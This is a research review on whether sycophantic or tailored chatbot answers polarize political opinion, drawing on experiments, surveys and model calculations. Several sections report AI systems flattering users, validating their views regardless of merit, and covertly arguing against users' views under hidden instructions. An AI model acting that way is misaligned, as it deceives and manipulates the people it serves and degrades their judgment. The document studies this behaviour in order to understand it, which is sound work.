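|---|---|---|---|
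| Agrees with each person | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Argues for rent control with both | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| Argues against each person's view | 65 | 35 | 30 |

The chatbot is equally influential in every row, but only the agreeing version moves the two people's views further apart. Most persuasion experiments resemble the other rows. A persuader pushes people away from their existing views, whereas a sycophantic chatbot leaves those views unchanged or makes them more extreme. Whether a persuasive chatbot succeeds or fails therefore doesn't show whether tailoring divides people or is harmless.

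Agreeable answers can also affect beliefs by keeping them from changing. Suppose two people's views sit at 70 and 30 on a 100-point scale, and ordinary reading would have brought them to 65 and 35. A chatbot that keeps them at 70 and 30 has left them further apart than they would have been, but surveys before and after the conversation would show no change. To detect this effect, researchers need a comparison group that reads whatever it would have read without the chatbot.

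### Do agreeing chatbots harden political views?

Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this most directly, in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, another with a version told to question them, and a third with a version given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026).

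Extremity here means how strongly a person leans to either side. Iyer (2025) gives the main figures in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeing one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, though the researchers had expected it to. The experiments therefore show what an assistant could do if its developer made it agreeable enough. An ordinary assistant may also have little time to give in to the user during a brief chat, whereas the personas that Bisbee and colleagues built had many turns to argue.

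People consistently preferred the agreeing chatbots to the disagreeing ones and chose to use them. They also thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. Sharma, Liao and Xiao found a similar failure to notice bias, but no conclusive effect on attitudes.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a conflicting result. Its researchers told a chatbot to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, while a comparison group had a non-political conversation. The political conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that the chatbot could strengthen them. The chatbots in the Rathje experiments were told to validate people, which may work differently from supplying extra arguments, but nobody has tested that explanation.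 For now, one political conversation appears to harden views only slightly, and the effect may not be reliable.

### Personal disputes and the missing neutral chatbot

The effects look much larger in arguments between friends, partners or colleagues. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

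| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Both outcomes use seven-point scales, and each figure is the difference between people who got affirming replies and people who got critical ones. Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return for similar advice. In one experiment, people who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more, but it influenced their judgment no more than a reply labelled as AI.

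None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the critical replies could have caused much of the difference. Rathje and colleagues did include a control group, and their gun-control figures show a gap in extremity of almost 5 points between people who used the agreeing chatbot and those who used the disagreeing one. Nearly half of that gap came from the disagreeing chatbot. If the 1.04-point difference in the live disputes divided the same way, agreement would account for a little over half a point.

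Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks, people held 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The experiment had 1,364 participants, including a control group that used no chatbot. Those with the agreeable version felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Their certainty also didn't grow over the three weeks. This is evidence against the idea that repeated agreement makes people steadily more certain, although the chatbot kept no memory between conversations and the topics weren't political.

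The agreeable version was still popular. When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. The evidence for Brady and Finkel's argument about profit is therefore stronger for personal advice than for politics, where Hall and his colleagues found that people liked neutral answers best.

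### Is it the flattery or the facts?

A chatbot that agrees with a user usually both validates them and supplies evidence for their side. Rathje and colleagues tested these separately in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). When the chatbots offered facts, people who talked to one that agreed with them ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to one that disagreed. When the chatbots offered no facts, there was no difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

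*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how selected facts could mislead even a perfectly logical person. It treats sycophancy as a bias in which evidence people see. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that rent control reduces the supply of housing, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that 70% of studies would find a reduction if rent control does reduce supply, and 40% would if it doesn't. Each study that finds a reduction then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If a chatbot presents three such studies and nothing else, the odds rise to about 8 to 1, or 89%. But if the person knows that the chatbot would have found three such studies whatever the truth, seeing them isn't evidence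 for either view, and the belief should stay at 60%.

In this example, the user's belief hardens only because they mistake a selected sample for a fair one. That fits the finding that people see chatbots that agree with them as unbiased. It also means every fact in an answer can be true, so checking for errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same paper describes an experiment in which people tried to find a rule behind sequences of numbers. Among the 105 who used GPT with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. But people may become more confident just by working on a puzzle for three rounds, and the task did not test beliefs tied to party loyalty.

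Flattery may still have some effect of its own. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports an experiment that varied the slant of the information and the chatbot's tone when people read about ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes, and a highly sycophantic tone had a smaller but significant one.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found no link between sycophancy and opinion change in *The AI's Poker Face*, a study of 616 people in Britain. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and a fourth only recorded their own views. An AI judge labelled 87% to 98% of the conversations sycophantic, depending on the chatbot's instructions. With so few non-sycophantic conversations to compare, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The judge also counted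 disagreement as sycophantic if the chatbot softened it enough, so the label covered more than telling people they were right.

### When the chatbot has a slant of its own

A biased chatbot can change the views of people who disagree with it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had Democrats and Republicans talk to politically biased chatbots, and both groups moved towards the chatbot's position. If everyone used chatbots with the same bias, public opinion would therefore shift without necessarily becoming more divided.

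The feminism conversations followed this pattern. On an 11-point scale, a chatbot told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view, compared with people who only recorded their opinions. A chatbot told to maintain the opposite moved them 0.38 points the other way. GPT-4o with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", even though the judge found flattery in 98% of those conversations.

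This uninstructed chatbot had more effect on people who leaned towards "too far". By Frantzi and colleagues' estimates, two people who started 5 points apart would end about 4.5 points apart after talking to it, compared with 5.1 without a chatbot. A chatbot can evidently flatter people without hardening their opinions if its arguments oppose those opinions. However, the experiment covered one topic and one older model, and people already at the "not far enough" end had little room to move further.

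*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports no such effect from a model's default slant. Models told to argue for a side were clearly persuasive, but models that simply provided information had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful. A default slant may therefore matter only on some subjects, while an instruction to argue has a much more consistent effect.

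Even a chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade may have little influence in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

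Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation in which it argued openly moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force users to continue a political argument.

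The 1-point result depends on how often people raised the policy. Politics was rare in Zu's chat logs, and a single economic policy would come up even less often. The experiment is therefore a better test of what covert persuasion would achieve in normal use than of how persuasive each covert argument can be. The chatbot also opposed people's views. One that agreed with them for eight weeks would meet less resistance, but it would have just as few opportunities to influence them.

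### Why personalized persuasion adds so little

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these persuasion studies, also tested whether tailoring arguments to the individual makes them more persuasive. In the study, 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Personalizing the arguments added less than one percentage point to their effect.

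Conversation itself mattered more. GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive in a conversation than in a single written message, which implies effects of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment faded at the same rate, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, four times the effect of the covert arguments.

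*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit from personalization. Targeted messages were not much more persuasive than one generic message. Conversations were not much more persuasive either, which conflicts with the British result.

In both studies, personalizing meant choosing different arguments for the same conclusion, even for people with opposite views. When chatbots tailor political answers, they often change the conclusion itself, as GPT-5.5 did on abortion. The small benefit from personalized arguments is good evidence against the fear that a campaign could use personal data to talk each voter into anything, but it provides almost no information about whether people become surer of their views when a chatbot agrees with them.

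Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, largely because the AI could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A chatbot that sides with its user can supply information just as fast, and the user has less reason to question it.

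### Can chatbots correct mistakes?

On questions with a factual answer, a chatbot can bring people's beliefs closer together by moving everyone towards the truth. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, found that people learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the internet themselves. This is reassuring for those who fear that chatbots will leave voters misinformed, but it only partly supports the shared-information view. If people learn as much from a search engine, replacing it with a chatbot doesn't make the public better informed.

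Chatbots have also weakened conspiracy beliefs, again apparently because they presented facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that discussed such beliefs with people. A version that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, lowered belief by 11.62 points, about as much as the standard persuasive version. Only a version told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument did clearly worse. Warning people that the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

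A warning about political bias did make a chatbot less persuasive in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The study tested GPT-4.1 in December 2025 and January 2026 on 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The chatbot had three rounds to change each person's mind and was told to stay truthful.

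Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party, and described donations or remarks that seemed to favour it. The information about Altman was all true, and the researchers could write a warning for supporters of either party.

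| Information before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The true reduction in persuasion could be somewhat larger, because the researchers selected people who had just endorsed a mistaken belief, and some would probably have endorsed it less strongly when asked again, even without a conversation. If this accounted for 0.2 points of the change in every group, the warning would have reduced the chatbot's own effect from 1.0 to 0.66 points, or by 34%.

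People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and afterwards they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Persuasion therefore seems to depend partly on whether people think the chatbot is on the other side. A chatbot that contradicts its users may give that impression even if they see no warning, since people in the Rathje experiments regarded disagreeing chatbots as highly biased.

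## What can experiments on individuals show about division across a society?

Experiments on individuals can show whether a tailored answer changes the person who reads it. Division across a society also depends on how many people read such answers, what they would have read instead, and whom they talk to. By a rough calculation, one exposure to the tilt found in real ChatGPT accounts would barely widen the gap between American parties. Frequent use or much stronger tailoring could make the effect large enough to matter.

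### From one answer to a divided public

For tailored answers to push two groups' opinions apart, six things have to happen:

1. Assistants give the two groups different answers.
2. People ask political questions and read the answers.
3. The answers replace sources that were more varied, or that both groups shared.
4. People's beliefs move towards the slant of the answers.
5. The movement lasts long enough to add up.
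6. The groups move away from each other, not in the same direction.

Audits test whether answers differ, while persuasion experiments test whether beliefs change and sometimes whether the change lasts. Strong evidence for one step toward division can't show that a society becomes more divided if another step fails. For example, a slanted answer could bring two parties closer together if it replaced a more partisan website.

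Fragmentation of information needs fewer steps than division of opinion, since two groups can learn different facts without anyone changing their mind.

### Variation within parties and between them

Fragmentation is a property of a population, so researchers can't find it by studying one person at a time. One way to measure it is to score everything people read for political slant and then split the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

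total variance = average variance within parties + variance between the parties' averages

With two parties of equal size, the variance between them is the square of half the gap between their averages. In the invented examples below, slant runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and all members of a party read the same mix of material. The variance within a party therefore also measures how varied each member's reading is.

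| | Party averages | Variance within parties | Variance between parties | Share between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −2 and +2 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| People see more, parties share less | −4 and +4 | 25 | 16 | 39% |
| People see less, parties share more | −0.5 and +0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Each party gets its own standard answer | −2 and +2 | 1 | 4 | 80% |

A researcher who measured only the range that each person saw would report an improvement in the second row. In the last row, the parties' averages are as far apart as before and what they read hardly overlaps, even though total variance falls from 13 to 5, which could be mistaken for convergence.

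Averages can also hide division in an experiment on beliefs, since equal movements to the left and right cancel out. Rathje and colleagues avoided this by measuring how extreme participants' views were.

### How many people ask AI about politics?

Estimates of how many adults use AI for election information vary widely with the wording of the question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. CITP cites a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center in which 40% of adults have used AI for election-related information.

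Other surveys suggest that both figures are plausible for different kinds of use. In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, an April 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics. That leaves up to 44% who did so at least occasionally, on any political subject.

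AI summaries in search results reach many people who never chose to ask an AI anything. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of US adults read them, while 13% got news from chatbots. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) ran thousands of real search queries through Google, and 42% of the American searches returned an AI answer. But the one small check for personalization in these summaries found almost none, so the most widely read AI answers may also be the least tailored.

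Estimates from chat logs differ on how often people raise politics with AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a conference just before the midterms where Jonathan Nagler of New York University reported that political questions made up 5% to 18% of queries in data from Grok and from ChatGPT users who had donated their conversations. Most of these questions asked for facts, and far fewer asked for a judgment such as whom to vote for. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* gives a much lower share of about 0.5% for American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, roughly the same as for home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

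The logs differ partly because the research teams defined politics differently and partly because people use the products for different things. The effect could still matter even if the share of political conversations is low. Facebook's executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds, but that was still an enormous amount of political material. People's preference for factual questions is probably more important than the low share, because assistants tailor their answers to those questions less.

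### A rough estimate of the effect on the party gap

A simple formula combines these figures:

change in the party gap = share using AI for politics × opinion change per unit of slant × (slant towards Democrats' side + slant towards Republicans' side)

The Carter Center figure gives a share of 0.4, and CITP's audit gives a slant of 0.10 standard deviations for each side, if the average tilt applies equally to both parties. The opinion change per unit of slant is an assumption. A value of 0.05 means that when an answer leans one standard deviation further towards the reader's side, the reader's opinion moves by 0.05 standard deviations. The result is:

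0.4 × 0.05 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.004 standard deviations

Using Pew's 8% instead of 40% lowers the estimate from 0.004 to 0.0008 standard deviations. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, the larger estimate would widen the gap by a tenth of a point.

The 0.05 figure is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has measured it for ordinary assistants. If the true value were 0.2, the gap would widen by 0.016. People may also give AI answers less weight than information from other sources. Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans identical information labelled as either AI search or conventional search, and on average people trusted it less with the AI label. Republicans trusted the AI-labelled information more than Democrats did, so the same slant could shift the two groups' views by different amounts.

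Repetition could matter more than any of these corrections, but its effect depends on how quickly opinions drift back. In the large British persuasion experiment, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If effects fade at that rate and each new answer has the same influence as the last, the gap eventually levels off at:

long-run change = change from one exposure / (1 − share remaining at the next exposure)

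| Frequency of exposure | Share remaining at the next exposure | Long-run change, 40% use | Long-run change, 8% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 40% | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Once a week | 81% | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Once a day | 97% | 0.13 | 0.027 |

The daily figure for 40% of adults is unrealistic because only about a quarter of Americans use a chatbot every day for any purpose. Later answers on the same subject would probably also add less than earlier ones.

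If tailoring were ten times as strong, every figure in the table would be ten times larger, and weekly use by 40% of adults would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations. Shifts of that relative size do appear in audits where users state strong opinions. But if only one user in ten gets such answers and the rest get neutral ones, the average effect equals the original estimate. Those users would move ten times as far as the average, and they might be the people who talk about politics most.

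The formula also treats the alternative to an AI answer as neutral, but whether AI answers widen or narrow the gap depends on what they replace. If people would otherwise have read something that leaned 0.30 towards their own side, an answer that leans 0.10 reduces the slant they see by 0.20. With 40% use, the gap would then shrink by 0.008 after one exposure, even though every answer leaned towards its reader's side.

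Google's AI summaries seem to replace some web pages. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Lieb found that people click on fewer links when a summary appears. The pages they skipped could have been partisan blogs or encyclopedias, and click counts can't measure what people stopped reading elsewhere, in newspapers or on social media.

### Do Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants?

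Experimenters usually assign each participant an assistant, whereas ordinary users choose their own. That choice could divide people even without personalization, because models differ in their default answers. It also affects how much tailoring people get, since some products in Timoneda's audit shifted their answers toward the user much more than others did.

Research by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gives some reason to doubt that people want a partisan assistant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Hall reports in Free Systems that supporters of both parties liked neutral answers best, and *AI's Political Architecture* adds that independents also seemed to prefer less slanted answers. People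 said they were more likely to consider using a model that gave neutral answers.

People choosing between two partisan bots mostly pick the one on their own side. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one, while 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one. This is consistent with Hall's finding, since a person can prefer neutral answers and still choose whichever slanted bot is closer to their views. It suggests that a market with only partisan assistants would divide people, though less cleanly among conservatives, more than a third of whom chose the left-leaning bot.

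There is little sign yet of such a division among ordinary users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots, counting people who lean towards each party. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) lists the share of adults who used each product (44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude), but it doesn't break these figures down by party. Still, even if every Grok user were a Republican, only about one in six Republicans would use it.

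EMI's market research survey, *From I've heard of that to I use it*, gives figures by party. ChatGPT had reached 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in the past 30 days, and the products ranked in much the same order whatever people's politics. This commercial survey is weaker evidence than Pew's, but a five-point difference is far smaller than we would expect if Democrats and Republicans used separate assistants.

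Campaign professionals are more divided. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes Claude as the Democratic tool, ChatGPT as the Republican one, and Grok as almost exclusive to Republicans. Because these people work in politics, their habits may be weak evidence about voters. Differences in use can also have nothing to do with ideology. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans frequently used AI at work, but *The Politics of AI* found that the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for education.

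Even if partisans chose different chatbot brands, they wouldn't necessarily hear more from their own side. For its persuasion experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* selected the most liberal and most conservative models on each topic. The conservative choices included Claude 4.6 Sonnet on gun control and Claude 4.5 Haiku on immigration. A Democrat who chose Claude for its reputation could therefore get answers to the right of those a Republican got from GPT-4o. Openly partisan products would remove this mismatch. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested two overtly political chatbots alongside five mainstream ones and noted that newer models on conservative social media sites were dividing the market, though those models performed unevenly.

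### Topics, time and new models

Experimenters also choose the topic, and they tend to pick disputes on which people already have firm opinions. Outside an experiment, someone might be more likely to ask about a county council race they know nothing about. An answer could influence that person more than it would influence a participant assigned to discuss abortion. But the assistant would also have less information for tailoring its answer, because the user has no opinion to echo and the race may not follow familiar party lines.

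Long use could strengthen or weaken the effect. An assistant may learn more about a user's politics over months, and the user may come to trust it more. But the user may also notice that the assistant agrees with everything and start to discount its answers. Ten-minute experiments can't show which of these happens. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion can't either, because its chatbot opposed users' views.

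Companies keep replacing the models. A liberal who switched from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 would have gone from an assistant that echoed their views on abortion to one that didn't, so adding up one version's effect over a year would misstate the total effect on that person. An update also reaches all of a product's users at about the same time, which could move a whole population in one direction without changing the distance between its groups.

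### When people talk to each other

Experiments that isolate each participant leave out the discussions people have about what they read. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from late 2024 that put 1,265 people into online networks of 10 to 28. Participants rated how much they believed a political statement on a subject such as immigration or inflation, then saw other responses and could revise their rating. The control group saw responses from three other participants, while everyone else saw responses from two other participants and a personalized bot.

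The bot, built on GPT-4o mini, knew whether each statement was true. It predicted which news sources and style of argument a person would prefer, and used them to argue for the correct answer. On a five-point scale, people who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in the control group. (A table in the paper swaps the two labels, but the text and a chart agree on the direction.)

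Participants then chose three of six accounts to follow. About 70% of those with a bot followed it at least once. The people they followed were also more accurate, with an average error of 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group. Proma and colleagues conclude that the bot changed whom people wanted to listen to.

That second result is less secure than the change in beliefs. To make the groups comparable, Proma and colleagues dropped the most accurate account that each person followed, which was usually the bot for people who followed one and a human for everyone else. Suppose three humans have errors of 1, 2 and 3. A control participant who follows all three loses the best one, leaving an average error of 2.5. Someone who follows the bot and two of those humans chosen at random loses the bot, leaving an average of 2. The averages differ by 0.5 even though neither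 person sought out accurate accounts. The humans in the bot networks had also seen bots themselves, so their ratings had already become more accurate.

Still, the experiment shows that personalization doesn't have to divide people if the bots give everyone the same conclusion. A network of people whose bots agreed with them might have become more divided, and Proma and colleagues warn that malicious bots could spread falsehoods in the same way.

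Other researchers have used chatbots to reduce hostility between parties, which can rise or fall separately from disagreement about policy. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 posed as a partisan who defied expectations by disagreeing with a participant from the same party or agreeing with one from the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans either spent five minutes talking with a bot that played a typical supporter of the other party or discussed cats and dogs. They then chose between talking to a real person from the other party and reflecting on death for three minutes, and had to do whichever they chose. Both studies found that the conversations reduced hostility, but general-purpose assistants don't normally play a member of the opposing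 party.

### What simulations add

Simulations can follow a whole population for as long as a researcher likes, but the results depend on the rules the researcher writes. In a well-known model by Hegselmann and Krause (2002), people repeatedly average their opinions with those of everyone whose views are close enough to their own. Suppose four people have opinions of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and each listens to anyone within 25 points. After a few rounds, all four agree on 50.

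Now suppose that assistants first move each person 3 points away from the centre, to 17, 37, 63 and 83. The two people in the middle are now 26 points apart, so they stop listening to each other. The population splits into two pairs, at 27 and 73, with a permanent gap of 46 points between them. But if people listen to anyone within 30 points, all four reach 50 again and the 3-point move has no lasting effect. The model shows how a small effect could become a large one, but we can't use it to predict whether that would happen, because nobody knows whether real people stop listening at such a sharp limit.

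Opinions can also become less varied in simulations, as Qiu, He and colleagues found in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) when they modelled a loop in which people learn from a language model that in turn learns from them. They also found that the variety of ideas in public ChatGPT logs dropped after new versions of GPT came out. This is consistent with the loop, but other changes at the same time, such as a different mix of users, could have had the same effect. The analysis didn't divide people by party, so the drop could have occurred within each side while the distance between the sides stayed the same.

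### What happened with social media

Researchers had similar difficulties when they studied filter bubbles. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million Facebook users and found that the ranking of the news feed removed a little of the news from the other political side, while people's choice of friends removed more. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) used 2020 data on 208 million American users and found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news on Facebook. These studies measured what people saw and clicked on, but couldn't show whether it changed anyone's opinions.

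Academics working with Facebook's owner, Meta, ran experiments on social media and polarization during the 2020 US election. In a study of 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third in some users' feeds. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Both changes altered what people saw for about three months, but neither measurably affected polarization. Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the effects on polarization were again close to zero.

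The results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months does little to that person's politics, but they don't show what effect Facebook had over the previous decade. Participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, and newspapers and politicians still wrote for an audience that used social media. Any influence that worked through other people would therefore have reached both groups in each experiment, so comparing the groups couldn't reveal it. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the unchanged feeds differed somewhat from what users normally saw.

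The timing may matter too. In an earlier experiment, people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterms became less polarized on political issues, so a null result from one election isn't enough to establish what a technology does in general.

Comparisons across a population avoid some of these problems. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarization in the United States had grown most among older people, who were the least likely to use the internet and social media. Researchers could make the same comparison for chatbots, which are used by 66% of adults under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. If the party gap grew faster among the young, AI would be one possible cause among many. If it didn't, a large direct effect would be hard to defend, although AI could still affect older people through the news they watch or the people they know.

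### Studies that could detect an effect

The main obstacle for a short experiment is size. If an answer moves each user by 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005 standard deviations, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is roughly:

people per group = 15.7 / (effect in standard deviations)² = 15.7 / 0.005² ≈ 630,000

Surveying everyone beforehand reduces the number of participants needed to about 120,000, if people's earlier and later opinions have a correlation of 0.9. An experiment as large as the one on like-minded Facebook posts would still be too small, so finding no effect wouldn't rule out the estimate.

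A long panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, makes the effect easier to detect because it has time to build up. With weekly exposure and the rate of fading assumed earlier, each user would eventually move by about 0.026 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 23,000 people per group, or 4,400 if they were also surveyed beforehand. The panel would need to record which model each person used and when it changed.

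Researchers could randomly assign half the panel to keep memory on and half to turn it off for several months. CITP's audit switched memory for individual questions, which shows how memory affects answers but leaves no time for opinions to change. Over months, people with memory off might find the assistant less useful and use it less, so researchers would also have to track how much each group used it. To capture the effect of people talking to each other, they could assign settings by friendship group or town, varying the share of people in each with memory on from none to all.

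Companies sometimes release a feature in some countries before others, or to paying customers first. Researchers can then compare changes over the same period:

effect = change where the feature arrived − change where it hadn't yet arrived

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges in this way to study its effect on mental health. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* applied the same method to election dates. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May 2026. In the eight with enough data to analyse, the share of conversations that were political rose by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%, relative to 22 states that voted later. Only two of 210 topics rose more, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The method works only if the two groups of places would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is more plausible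 for neighbouring states over two months than for different countries over two years.

With any of these designs, researchers can't see what people asked or read unless participants also donate their chat logs. The data behind the Claude analysis contain only totals by topic, month and state, so no one can link a conversation to a person's party. Researchers could make that link with logs donated by panel members, and could use browser histories to see which sources the assistant had replaced. CITP let participants read every answer before sharing it and hide any part they wished. A larger study would need a similar safeguard, but it should record what kind of passage people hide, because the personal details they remove may be the ones the assistant used to tailor its answer.
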